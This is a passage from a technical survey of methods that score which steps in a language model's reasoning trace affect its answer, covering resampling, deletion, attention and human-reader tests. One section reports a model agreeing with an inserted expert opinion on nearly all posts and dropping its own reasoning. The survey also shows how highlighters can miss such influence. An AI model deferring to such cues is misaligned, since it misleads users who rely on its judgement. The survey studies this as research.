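Bachmann and colleagues plotted the chance of a correct answer, which they call the potential, for a wider range of models, with up to 70 billion parameters, using 128 rollouts per point. They prove that the potential can't fall on average over traces that end correctly. But on AIME problems that the models didn't always solve, it rose more or less steadily in only 15% to 45% of individual correct traces, depending on the model. Some correct traces had sharp drops where the model tried an approach that usually led to a wrong answer, though it recovered this time.

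The sharp rises didn't always come where a person would expect. In one problem, a woman walks nine kilometres and then stops at a coffee shop. A small model set up two equations and solved them for her walking speed. Most people would consider this the hard part, but the model's chance of success barely changed. The chance rose steeply when the model put the speed back into an equation to find the time spent in the shop. The model usually got the algebra right but often made mistakes in this easier step. In another trace, the chance stayed near zero until the model gave the correct final answer, which it described as a guess.

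### Adding an expert's opinion

The hint tests described earlier check whether a trace mentions the hint. Du and colleagues used self-advantage to test whether the reasoning still affects the answer when a hint is present. They chose 100 posts in which people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case, the community's strong verdict was that the author was in the wrong. The 1.7-billion-parameter model judged each post twice in thinking mode, once unchanged and once with an added remark that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong.

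The model agreed with the supposed expert on 37 posts without the remark and on 95 with it. The share of traces containing at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the remark to 15% with it. The traces were only slightly shorter with the remark, at about 16 steps instead of 19, but in the example that Du and colleagues plot, the chance of the final answer started close to 1 and stayed there.

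Part of this drop is built into the measure, because a remark that makes one answer nearly certain leaves almost no advantage to distribute. But the same drop occurred among the 37 posts where the model would have agreed with the expert anyway. In those posts, the remark left the answer the same but removed the model's need to reason its way to it.

Macar and colleagues found that a professor's opinion influenced a trace gradually, whereas the curve here is flat from the start. The results differ because Macar and colleagues moved the trace to a question without the hint, so the hint could affect the answer only through the written text. Here the remark stays in the prompt during every rollout and can settle the answer whatever the trace contains, so even a step that openly cites the expert may have no advantage. Because the sentence that decided the answer was in the question, a highlighter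 based on self-advantage would leave most of these traces unmarked, and a user could easily take that to mean there was nothing to worry about.

### Necessary steps with no advantage

Du and colleagues' true-or-false expression shows where advantage differs from counterfactual necessity, which concerns what would have happened if the model had written something different. Take the invented expression "(true or false) and (not false)". Suppose that 99% of the time, a model correctly writes that the first bracket is true and then always gets the final answer right. The other 1% of the time, it writes that the bracket is false and always gets the answer wrong.

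The chance of a correct answer is 0.99 before the step and 1 after it, so the advantage is only 0.01. Yet replacing the step with its alternative would change the answer every time. An exact formula connects the two measures. If π is the probability that the model writes step a at this point, then

V = π × Q(a) + (1 − π) × Q(other steps),

where Q(other steps) is the average chance after the alternatives. Subtracting V from Q(a) and rearranging gives

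Q(a) − Q(other steps) = A / (1 − π).

Du and colleagues call the left-hand side the leave-one-out advantage. Here it is 0.01/0.01 = 1, the largest possible value. In the earlier counterfactual importance example, 80% of rollouts with the step reached the first answer, 60% of rollouts without it did, and 60% of the replacements were paraphrases. The advantage is therefore 0.20, and the leave-one-out advantage is 0.20/0.40 = 0.50. This equals the difference between the 80% of rollouts that reached the first answer with the step and the 30% that reached it when the replacement had a different meaning. Du and colleagues didn't test this measure because it requires deciding when two differently worded steps count as the same.

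A highlighter based on necessity would mark the evaluation of both brackets, and in a longer calculation it would mark nearly every line. One based on advantage would mark neither evaluation. But if the model made its rare slip of writing that the first bracket was false, that step would have a correctness-based advantage of −0.99 and would be the most prominent in the trace. Advantage therefore shows where this trace departed from what the model usually does, which is useful for investigating an unusual answer. It is less useful to someone who wants to follow the argument, since the unmarked steps may be essential to it. Bachmann and colleagues make the same point about a long multiplication, which the model may carry out reliably but can't skip.

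### Labels for process reward models

Developers were already using rollouts to score steps so that they could train process reward models. These models grade each step of a solution, and developers use the grades to train a language model or to choose the best of several solutions. Human graders are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a separate model to complete the solution eight times from each step. A step's hard label is "good" if at least one completion reaches the right answer, and its soft label is the share of completions that do.

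The published formula for that score uses only the success rate after the step, which makes it a Q-value, and Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) classify it that way in *Rewarding Progress*. Du and colleagues appear to be mistaken in describing it as mathematically equivalent to advantage. A step's Q-value is higher if the solution was already going well before that step. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 outranks one that raises it by 0.20 because it started from a better position. Highlighting high Q-values would therefore mark most of the later steps in any successful trace, including routine ones.

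Setlur and colleagues therefore reward advantage, but measure it with rollouts from a different model than the one in training. A very strong model can finish the problem from almost any step, and a very weak one nearly always fails, so with either one the steps get advantages near zero. The highlights on a given trace would also depend on which model produced the rollouts. Reinforcement learning with these advantage rewards needed five to six times fewer samples than with rewards for the final answer alone.

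The jumps can also serve as training data. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a search for "pivotal tokens" that splits a solution into parts and keeps splitting any part across which the chance of success changes by more than a threshold. This takes far fewer rollouts than testing every position, but it can miss a rise and a fall that cancel out within the same part. That could happen fairly often, since few of Bachmann and colleagues' curves rose steadily.

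None of these scores directly measures whether a step is true. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared how well reward models find the first error in a solution, using a score out of 100 that combines performance on flawed and flawless solutions. A model trained on 860,000 solutions with rollout labels scored 40.1. Training on the same solutions with steps judged by a language model raised the score to 46.5, and training on about 264,000 human-labelled examples gave 56.5. Rollout labels can be wrong because a model can recover from a false step or make a mistake after a correct one. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) adds that later reflection inflates the scores of wrong steps.

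Comparing the chance of success before and after a step, as *GenPRM* (2025) does, helps only partly. *GenPRM* reports poor results from requiring every good step to raise that chance, presumably because many good steps leave it unchanged. Some false steps also leave it unchanged. For example, if $120 is the right bill for the flower bed, the false sum of 159 gets the full score under both *Math-Shepherd* labels, because every rollout then uses 169.

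## Experiments that delete or mask steps, and measurements inside the model

Researchers can change one part of the original trace, keep the rest, and have the model read the result. This takes much less compute than running rollouts, because a single reading gives the probability of every token in the text. Other methods only record what happens inside the model as it reads the unchanged trace. Because the text is fixed, none of these methods can show what the model would have written instead.

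### Cutting traces short and adding mistakes

The earliest of these experiments tested whether a model used its reasoning at all. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its traces averaged only four sentences. In one test, they cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer each time. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the first model continued from there.

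The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model had less need to reason about science because it got 82% to 96% of those questions right without any reasoning, compared with 28% of the algebra problems. But on a set of logic questions, reasoning changed answers more often than on any other set except algebra, even though it raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

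In one algebra problem, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those people owned at least four. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6% instead of 7.2%, found that 6% wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. It had clearly followed the altered text, since the correct 7.2% was still an option and slightly closer to 6%.

These tests produce a figure for a whole set of questions, not a score for each step. After a cut, the model has to answer at once, as in the forced-answer experiments that Bogdan and colleagues later ran, but after an inserted mistake it can keep writing and correct itself.

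### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, turned the idea of adding mistakes into a score for each step. They stop the trace right after the step, add the words "The final result is" and measure the probability of y, the answer that the model gives after its full trace. They do this four times, with the step intact or altered and with everything before it intact or altered. The alterations are small random changes to numbers. The score combines two differences:

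N = P(y | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(y | earlier steps intact, step altered)

S = P(y | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(y | earlier steps altered, step altered)

True-Thinking Score = (|N| + |S|) / 2.

N measures whether the model needs the step when the earlier reasoning is sound, and S measures whether the step can lead the model to y when the earlier reasoning is flawed. Suppose a trace ends with a check of its own arithmetic. With the earlier steps intact, the probability of y is 0.96 with the check and 0.94 with an altered check, so N is 0.02. With the earlier steps altered, those probabilities are 0.55 and 0.05, so S is 0.50. The score is 0.26. The check would look useless if judged by N alone, but the model relies on it when the earlier numbers are wrong.

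Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less, which means altering it shifts the probability of y by at most half a percentage point on average. On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of steps were decorative for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. For one 7-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, the mean score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. High- and low-scoring steps were mixed throughout the traces.

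The model does seem able to do without low-scoring steps. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps and asked Nemotron3-Super-120B to answer from the rest, it kept most of its accuracy. Removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced its accuracy. They also trained a smaller model on shortened traces and report that its reasoning became 66% shorter with no loss of accuracy on MATH, but their token counts fell only from 732 to 488, which is a reduction of one third.

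In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues calculated the average difference in activations between high- and low-scoring steps, then added it to the model's activations while it read an altered step that it had previously ignored. At the most effective layer, this made one Qwen model abandon its correct answer in 49.8% of cases on MATH, compared with 2.0% for a random change of the same size. Researchers can therefore at least partly control whether a model uses a step by changing its activations.

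Calling a low-scoring step "decorative" is still too strong. Because the model has to answer immediately, the score has the same weakness as forced answers and would probably understate the importance of the proposal to convert to decimal in the hexadecimal trace. Later steps did score higher on average, as expected when the model has to answer from whatever it has written so far.

The alterations can also be more obvious than intended. Zhao and colleagues give a trigonometry example of a decorative check in which the random changes turned a 1 into a 4 and cos² x into cos⁴ x, making the line plainly wrong. The model may have kept its answer because it noticed the error, rather than because it had ignored the check. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as "inherently approximate" and say that it may not capture every way a step affects the answer.

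### Deleting one unit at a time

AttriCoT, the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, splits a text into units of a size the user chooses and scores how much each unit affects every later one, including the answer. It splits the question too, so the scores can show that a step depends on a particular sentence in the question.

The method deletes one unit, has the model read what remains, and records the average log probability per token of each later unit. After doing this for every unit, it fits a linear equation for each unit t in the model's output:

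average log probability of unit t = c(t) + Σ w(i, t) × present(i), summed over all units i before t.

Here present(i) is 1 if unit i is in the text and 0 if it isn't. The constant c(t) is the predicted value with no earlier units, and the weight w(i, t) is the importance of unit i for unit t. When the method deletes only one unit at a time and doesn't penalize large weights, fitting the equation gives a weight equal to the log probability of unit t with everything present minus its log probability with unit i missing.

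In the flower-bed trace, step 3 gives the third side as 13 m and step 4 calculates the perimeter. Suppose the tokens in step 4 have an average log probability of −0.10 with all steps present and −0.70 without step 3. The weight is the difference, 0.60, so a typical token in step 4 is about e^0.60 ≈ 1.8 times as likely when step 3 is present.

A 144-sentence trace with a three-sentence question would need 147 deletions, each followed by one reading, instead of about 14,400 rollouts. Each reading covers every sentence after the deleted one, so the 147 readings would produce more than 10,000 pairwise scores.

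To test the scores, the researchers deleted the highest-ranked earlier units, up to 20% of them, and measured how far the log probability of the later unit fell. A larger fall means a better ranking. They used four models with 8 or 14 billion parameters and five datasets, covering grade-school maths, competition maths, graduate-level science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. The basic version of AttriCoT beat the other methods in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

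The method that scored closest to AttriCoT was an attention-masking method from Bogdan and colleagues. AttriCoT's scores were 3% to 19% higher than those of the better version of that method on grade-school maths, and nearly the same on logic puzzles. Asking a language model to rank the units worked much worse. On grade-school maths, the best such ranking got only 43% to 71% of AttriCoT's score, depending on which model had written the trace.

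This test favours AttriCoT because both delete units and measure the fall in log probability. The test shows that the scores predict the effect of further deletions, but not whether the final answer would change if the model could write the missing part again.

The linear equation also assumes that the effects of units add up. If two steps contain the same number, deleting either one may have little effect because the other remains, and both get low scores. A version that takes more computation also deletes random pairs of units, but its equation has no term for such overlaps. It improved the results on grade-school maths by less than 1%.

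### The text that deletion leaves behind

Deletion can leave text that the model would never have written. *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement* (Cui, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about a class of 40 students, a tenth of whom are absent. Deleting the sentence that calculates that 36 are present leaves the 36 unexplained in the next calculation, 36 × 3/4 = 27. The paper solves this by merging the two steps into (40 − 4) × 3/4 = 27.

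They delete steps to shorten the worked examples in prompts and the solutions in training data. Their measure is perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token).

A step counts as critical if removing it raises perplexity a lot. The perplexity is measured on the rest of the solution if the step comes from a training solution, and on the model's responses to other questions if it comes from a worked example in a prompt. Neither measurement directly shows whether the step changed an answer.

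Perplexity nevertheless predicted accuracy well when Cui and colleagues removed random steps from the worked examples. For a small Llama model, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy ranged from −0.69 to −0.997 across three simple maths tasks. Which steps they could remove without losing accuracy depended on the model. When they cut the examples for solving linear equations from seven steps to four, most models stayed as accurate, but LLaMA3-8B became less accurate.

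A high deletion score may therefore reflect a broken sentence rather than an important idea. In a rollout, the model would probably calculate the 36 again. Deletion scores can also be too low for important steps because, as Du and colleagues point out, the remaining text can restore the missing information. In the flower-bed trace, deleting the third side in step 3 would hardly affect the total in step 6, because step 4 already uses the 13 m to calculate the perimeter.

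In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues avoid part of this problem by deleting many steps from the same trace. They stop when deleting any other step would break one of two conditions. At least four out of five forced answers must be correct, and the model must still assign the shortened trace a reasonably high probability. The second condition rules out some unnatural text.

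The researchers use gradients to decide which steps to delete first. These measure how much a tiny change in a step's internal representation would affect the probability of later steps. Across five models and two sets of maths problems, the remaining steps made up 18% to 31% of the part of the trace needed to reach the answer. Deleting steps in random order left 22% to 33%, though it left fewer steps than the gradient-based order in one of the ten comparisons.

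The small gap between the two suggests that several different sets of steps may be enough to reach the answer. If so, highlighting the remaining steps as *the* critical ones would be misleading, because deleting steps in a different order might have left different ones. The small gap also shows why a deletion score needs a random baseline, which *ICE* (2026) includes in its preliminary tests of removing or keeping sets of steps.

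### Where the model directs its attention

A transformer passes information between tokens through components called attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and the weights add up to 1. The head then combines information from those tokens according to the weights:

output for token i = Σ P(i, j) × V(j), summed over tokens j up to i,

where P(i, j) is the attention weight and V(j) is the information that the head can take from token j.

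Bogdan and colleagues looked for "receiver heads", attention heads that repeatedly concentrate on a few sentences. For each head, they averaged the attention weights between each pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. A head counts as a receiver head if a few sentences receive far more of this attention than the rest. Heads that did this on half of the problems tended to do it on the other half too (r = 0.67).

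These heads attended most to plans, expressions of doubt and self-checks, and little to calculations. Plans and expressions of doubt also ranked high in the resampling experiments, but self-checks ranked low. The model may often attend to a self-check even when the check doesn't change the answer.

Attention weights alone don't show which explanation is right. A large weight P(i, j) has little effect if V(j) contains little useful information, or if later layers don't use the result. A head's weights must add up to 1, so some tokens get weight even when none are relevant to the head. A sentence's position also affects its score. When a sentence comes later, attention is split across more preceding text, which lowers its score, but it is also closer to the sentences that follow, which raises its score. Bogdan and colleagues only partly correct for this by leaving out the nearest sentences.

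They also tested whether receiver heads matter by switching off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy on 32 maths problems fell from 64.1% to 27.7% when these were receiver heads, and to 37.3% when they were mostly other heads from the same layers. With 256 heads switched off, the two accuracies differed by only about four percentage points. This suggests that receiver heads matter as a group, but switching off a head removes its attention to every sentence, so the result doesn't show that any particular sentence mattered.

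Combining attention with deletion gives better evidence. In *ATTNPO* (2026), researchers scored steps with the attention head that best separated essential steps from redundant ones. Removing the highest-scoring 30% of steps reduced performance on AIME problems, while removing the lowest-scoring 30% had little effect.

Nikankin and colleagues used the model's activations rather than its attention. They trained a small classifier on the activations to distinguish steps that remained after their deletions from steps they had deleted early. It was right at least 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it used only activations available before the model wrote the next step. A classifier trained on one model's activations could also identify important steps in another model's traces. But Nikankin and colleagues left out the steps they deleted late, which were probably the hardest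 to classify, so accuracy on a complete trace would probably be lower.

### Blocking attention to a sentence

To test for causation, Bogdan and colleagues block attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measure how much the model's predictions for each later sentence change. For each token in the later sentence, they compute the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the block, then average the logarithms of these divergences.

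Unlike a rollout, blocking a sentence keeps the rest of the trace fixed and is meant to isolate direct effects. In the hexadecimal trace, the model decided in sentence 12 to check its answer of 20 bits. Blocking that sentence had a particularly strong effect on sentence 43, which gave the conflicting answer of 19. It also strongly affected sentence 66, which suggested leading zeros as the reason for the difference.

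Blocking attention leaves the text intact, but it puts the model in a situation that didn't occur in training. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and compare the results with resampling, partly to check that the method still works. As with deletion, repeated information is a problem, because the model can still attend to a later sentence that contains the hidden number.

### Tracing a response back to the prompt

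Sometimes the decisive text is in the prompt rather than the reasoning trace. *DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole response fixed, including the reasoning and the answer, and measures how each prompt token affects the response's probability. The model reads the response once with the original prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens masked. A backward pass then divides the difference in log probability among those tokens. A token's score is positive if it supports the response and negative if it counts against it, and the scores add up to the whole difference.

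On a set of questions that require combining facts from a passage, DeltaTrace ranked all the supporting sentences near the top in 85% of cases with Qwen3-8B. An earlier method, FlashTrace, did so in 75% of cases, and another method, AttnLRP, in 87.5%. DeltaTrace is fast, taking 11.4 seconds in total for 16 examples.

This method doesn't score reasoning steps, so it can't replace the others. But it could help when something in the prompt determines the answer, as the expert's opinion did in Du and colleagues' test. Highlighting the prompt might reveal that influence, although Liang and colleagues didn't test such cases.

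### How far the methods agree

Bogdan and colleagues used Spearman correlation to compare three of their methods on the same 20 traces. The correlation equals 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Methods compared | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Blocked attention and resampling | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
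| Receiver heads and blocked attention | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

The agreement is weak but consistent. Resampling correlated positively with receiver heads in 18 of the 20 traces and with blocked attention in 19. Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations with blocked attention substantial, given that the methods measure partly different things and that resampling is noisy. This view has some merit, because resampling includes indirect effects that pass through other sentences, whereas blocking attention aims to exclude them. For sentences fewer than five places apart, where direct effects should dominate, the correlation between these two methods rose to 0.34.

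For a tool that highlights individual sentences, though, a correlation of 0.2 is very low. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the two methods will agree on which of two sentences matters more about 57% of the time, when chance would give 50%. If each highlights the top 14 sentences in a 144-sentence trace, they will have only two or three in common, compared with one or two by chance.

In the hexadecimal trace, for example, resampling picked out sentence 13 for its effect on the answer, whereas blocking attention picked out sentence 12 for its effect on later sentences. Both results are reasonable, but a single set of highlights labelled "important" would not show which kind of effect each sentence had.

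All three correlations also concern effects on later sentences, not on the final answer, so they don't show how well a ranking based on attention would match one based on counterfactual importance for the answer. Someone checking the answer is more likely to want the second ranking.

### Cost, access and weaknesses

No method is best in every respect, so a developer has to choose according to the purpose of the highlights and the access available.

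| Method | What it measures | Work for one trace | Access needed | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answers (Lanham and colleagues; Bogdan and colleagues) | Change in the answer if the model must stop at this point | Up to 100 short answers per step | Ability to continue a partial trace | Favours late calculations and misses early plans |
| Resampling (Bogdan and colleagues) | Change in final answers when the model writes a different step | 100 full rollouts per step | Ability to continue a partial trace | High cost; noisy when nearly all replacements are paraphrases |
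| Advantage (Du and colleagues) | Change in the chance of one outcome | 50 full rollouts per step | Ability to continue a partial trace | High cost; near zero for necessary steps that the model writes reliably |
| Altered numbers (Zhao and colleagues) | Change in the probability of the answer at this point | Four readings per step | Token probabilities | Obvious errors that the model may ignore; misses early plans |
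| Deleted units (*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*) | Change in the probability of later text | One reading per unit | Token probabilities | Unnatural gaps; repeated information hides a step's influence |
| Perplexity (Cui and colleagues) | Change in how predictable the text is | One test per remaining step, repeated after each removal | Token probabilities | Unnatural gaps; no direct test of the answer |
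| Smallest sufficient set (Nikankin and colleagues) | Whether the answer survives without the step | Gradients for each step, then five short answers per attempted deletion | Model internals | Different sets of steps may be sufficient |
| Blocked attention (Bogdan and colleagues) | Change in predictions for later sentences | One reading per sentence | Model internals | Unfamiliar conditions for the model; repeated information |
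| Receiver heads (Bogdan and colleagues) | Attention from later sentences | One reading | Model internals | Doesn't show causation; affected by position |
| DeltaTrace (Liang and colleagues) | Effect of prompt tokens on the whole response | Two readings and one backward pass | Model internals | Doesn't score reasoning steps |

Access may limit the choice of method more than computation does. A developer whose highlighter runs on someone else's model may receive only the finished text, which isn't enough for any of these methods. With full access, the methods that only read the trace are the most practical for a user who is waiting for an answer. But most of them measure effects on later text, so their highlights can show which sentences the rest of the trace depends on, but not which one determined the answer.

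## Tests of whether readers can tell which steps matter

A developer who has only the finished text of a reasoning trace can read it, or have another model read it, and mark the steps that look important. This will work if the text shows which steps matter, but then users could find those steps with little help. Otherwise, the developer or model will often mark the wrong steps. Researchers have tested whether people and models can identify the important steps from the text alone.

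### People predicting the effect of a deletion

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 people a test of 50 multiple-choice questions. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which had each solved 15 easy word problems from GSM8K. For each question the researchers chose a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence and had the model write the target again. The deleted sentence s_c counted as influencing the target s_t if the new version had a different meaning:

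M(q, s_1 … s_{t−1}) ≉ M(q, s_1 … s_{t−1} without s_c).

Here q is the problem, M is the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means that two sentences differ in meaning. The researchers never deleted the sentence just before the target, because the model would have written that sentence again. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new targets from 0 to 10. The researchers counted targets rated 2 or lower as different and those rated 8 or higher as the same, and left out those in between.

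Participants saw the problem, the trace up to the target, and four marked sentences, of which exactly one influenced the target. They also saw how the target would begin if that sentence were missing. In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find his weekly total. The trace went as follows, with most sentences paraphrased:

1. (A) James is doing sprints.
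2. (B) He runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, and each is 60 m.
3. The task is to find the weekly total.
4. (C) "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
5. (D) The components need to be understood first.
6. There are 3 sprints in a session and 3 sessions a week.

The target was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is C, a filler sentence, although B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the 60 metres. Without C, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Deleting B made no such difference, presumably because the model could still read the distance in the problem.

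Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, against 25% for guessing, a difference of about two correct answers out of 50. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. All of them had English as a first language and at least a bachelor's degree, and the top scorers earned a bonus. They spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, and those who took longer did no better. Neither did those who had a technical background, were familiar with reasoning traces or used AI often.

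On half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants agreed on an answer, and that answer was right only 40% of the time. Levy and colleagues call this consensus "a shared illusion", which is a little harsh, because the group did better than chance. The most popular answer was also right on 40% of all 50 questions, and random guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time. Still, the group's answers were far too inaccurate to rely on.

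The average also combines very different results for the two models. Participants got 37.8% right on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing. The researchers report that the difference is statistically significant, but their tests allow for variation between participants and not between questions. With only about 25 questions per model, a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference.

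### Changes in wording and changes in reasoning

How much this failure matters depends on what the deletions changed. In another question, a shopper buys 16 glasses at $5 each, except that every second glass costs 60% of that price. By its 17th sentence the model had correctly worked out the total of $64, and the target sentence was "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this sentence depended on the calculation that 60% of $5 is $3, but it depended on the opening sentence, "Okay, let's see." When that opening was deleted, the model stated the total it had already reached without first pausing to question it.

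Other questions contain even smaller changes. In a problem about dance classes, the target "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4" was replaced by a sentence that starts by multiplying 16 by 0.25, which is the same calculation but counted as a different step. In a problem about vacuum cleaners, the model responded to the deletion of the sentence that set out the sales by writing them out again. The researchers checked 200 of the similarity ratings by hand and agreed with all of them, but this only confirms that the sentences differed, and they could still belong to the same line of reasoning.

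The decoding method makes such changes more likely. To rule out random variation, Levy and colleagues used deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that in reasoning models, the two most probable tokens are often so close in probability that rounding differences between computers can reverse their order. Levy and colleagues avoided rounding differences by using the same hardware throughout, but a tiny change to the text can also reverse the order.

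Suppose a model has a 51% chance of starting its next sentence with "Wait" and a 49% chance of starting it with "Therefore", and that deleting a filler sentence swaps the two figures. Under deterministic decoding, the deletion would always change "Wait" to "Therefore", so the filler would seem to control what comes next. In ordinary sampling, the deletion would change about two sentences in a hundred. Conversely, a deletion that cut the chance of "Wait" from 95% to 55% would leave the deterministic output unchanged, so a fairly influential sentence could appear in the test as one of the wrong options. This is one reason Macar and colleagues consider a single trace inadequate for causal claims and sample many continuations instead.

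The test also concerns the next sentence, not the final answer. Both models solved all of these problems, so few of the deletions are likely to have changed an answer. Nikankin and colleagues deleted single steps in harder problems, paraphrased them or replaced them with filler, and in the vast majority of cases the model was still about as likely to reach the right answer. All the targets also came within the first 20 sentences of their traces, where models often restate the problem and announce what they will do.

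These objections weaken the conclusion that people misunderstand the model's reasoning, because a reader who can't predict that "Okay, let's see" will trigger a check 17 sentences later may still follow the arithmetic. But the objections don't support the idea that people can identify influential steps just by reading. Participants had only four options to choose from and a hint about the outcome, while a user reading a real trace has neither.

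People also sometimes missed a dependency that did involve the content. In a problem about sheep, the model's next calculation depended on the sentence stating that Seattle has 20 sheep, but most participants chose the sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many as Seattle. Their choice was logically reasonable, since that fact was just as necessary to the calculation. However, the model had repeated it right before the target, so deleting the earlier mention changed nothing.

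*State over Tokens* (2025), a later paper by the same researchers and Shauli Ravfogel, offers an explanation for such mismatches. It argues that the tokens of a trace carry the state of a computation from one cycle to the next, and that their meaning as English is a poor guide to this role. On that view, "let me break this down" could matter because it marks which stage the model has reached, even though a reader learns nothing from it. This could explain the James example, but so could a near tie between two tokens, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

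### Models ranking steps by their effect on the answer

Du and colleagues avoided several of these problems by asking about the final answer and measuring influence with 50 rollouts per step. Their readers were language models. Each model received the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step from it, and had to estimate that step's self-advantage from the text alone.

The researchers tested two kinds of reader, judges and critics, both built on the same four Qwen models, which have 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The judges had no extra training and were prompted to rate each step from −1 to 1. The critics were trained further on rollout results from five sets of maths problems. A critic estimated the chance of the final answer at each point in the trace, and a step's score was the difference between neighbouring estimates. They tested both kinds on held-out data from those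 five sets and on a sixth set the critics had never seen, the American competition AMC 23.

Only about 2% of the steps were consequential, so ordinary accuracy would be useless as a measure. A model that called every step unimportant would be right 98% of the time. The researchers instead had each reader rank the steps and looked at how near the top the consequential ones came. Two quantities describe such a ranking at any cutoff:

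precision = consequential steps above the cutoff / all steps above the cutoff

recall = consequential steps above the cutoff / all consequential steps.

Lowering the cutoff raises recall and usually lowers precision. PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. If two of 100 steps are consequential and a reader ranks them 2nd and 10th, precision is 1/2 at the 2nd step and 2/10 at the 10th, for an average of 0.35. Ranking them 10th and 40th gives an average of (1/10 + 2/40)/2, or about 0.08. A perfect ranking scores 1, and on this data a random one scores about 0.02.

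The judges did poorly. The best, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065 on the familiar datasets and 0.080 on AMC 23. The results also depended on how the judges were asked. When the researchers had them estimate the probability of the final answer before and after a step and took the difference, even the largest judge did no better than chance.

### The noise ceiling

Readers can't be expected to score 1 on this test, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts. To find a realistic maximum, Du and colleagues split the rollouts at each point into two halves of 25, then used one half to label the consequential steps and the other to rank them. The resulting score, called the noise ceiling, measures how well one round of measurement predicts another, and it was about 0.6.

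This ceiling is conservative because each half contains only 25 rollouts and is noisier than the full set. A very good reader could therefore beat it, and the largest critics slightly did in one comparison on traces from an 8-billion-parameter model. A less strict version takes the labels from all 50 rollouts. This favors the ranking, which shares half of its data with the labels.

Extra training brought the critics much closer to the ceiling only when the response ended in a wrong answer.

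| Critics' results | Correct responses | Incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| PR-AUC, familiar datasets | 0.065 to 0.10 | 0.28 to 0.30 |
| Noise ceiling for PR-AUC | 0.51 to 0.64 | About 0.6 |
| Precision in the top 0.5% of steps, familiar datasets | 0.08 to 0.16 | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| Precision in the top 0.5% of steps, AMC 23 | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.55 to 0.72 |
| Noise ceiling for that precision | 0.72 (familiar), 0.56 (AMC 23) | 0.61 to 0.62 |

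Precision in the top 0.5% is the share of consequential steps among the 0.5% that the critic ranks highest, which matters when someone can inspect only a few steps. For incorrect responses, precision roughly matched the ceiling at this cutoff but fell to about half the ceiling at 2%. For correct responses, it was low at every cutoff.

Part of the gap probably arises because the consequential step in an incorrect response is often the one that states the final answer, as the earlier analysis of step types showed. A critic can learn to pick out that step without understanding any of the reasoning, and Du and colleagues warn that this may inflate its score. Highlighting the final answer would do little for readers, who will look there anyway. The researchers also suggest that an obvious mistake may be easier to recognise than the insight that makes a solution work.

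The gap also depends on which outcome the advantage refers to. When the researchers repeated the test using the probability of the *correct* answer, the critics' overall PR-AUC on the familiar datasets was only 0.028 to 0.092, with a ceiling of 0.60. Relative to random guessing, the critics then did at least as well on correct responses as on incorrect ones. So text-only readers do not always find the important steps more easily in incorrect responses than in correct ones.

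The largest critic was hardly better than the smallest, and Du and colleagues suggest that the text of correct responses may hold little usable information about importance. That is plausible, but the critics learned from only five sets of 30 problems, and having so few examples could also explain why the larger ones did hardly any better. The judges, which needed no examples, improved about threefold from the smallest model to Qwen3.6-27B. None of them was close in ability to the strongest models now available, so their scores don't establish a limit on what a judge can do.

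### Steps a model can do without

Nikankin and colleagues tested text-only readers using a different definition of importance, counting a step as important if it remained after their deletions. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model than Du and colleagues' judges, to classify equal numbers of important and removable steps. Even with the whole trace, its accuracy was at most 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

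The researchers also had Gemini rank the steps and deleted them in that order, least important first. The steps that remained made up 31% to 43% of the relevant part of the trace. Deleting steps in a random order left less in all ten comparisons, so Gemini's ranking was worse than a random one by this measure.

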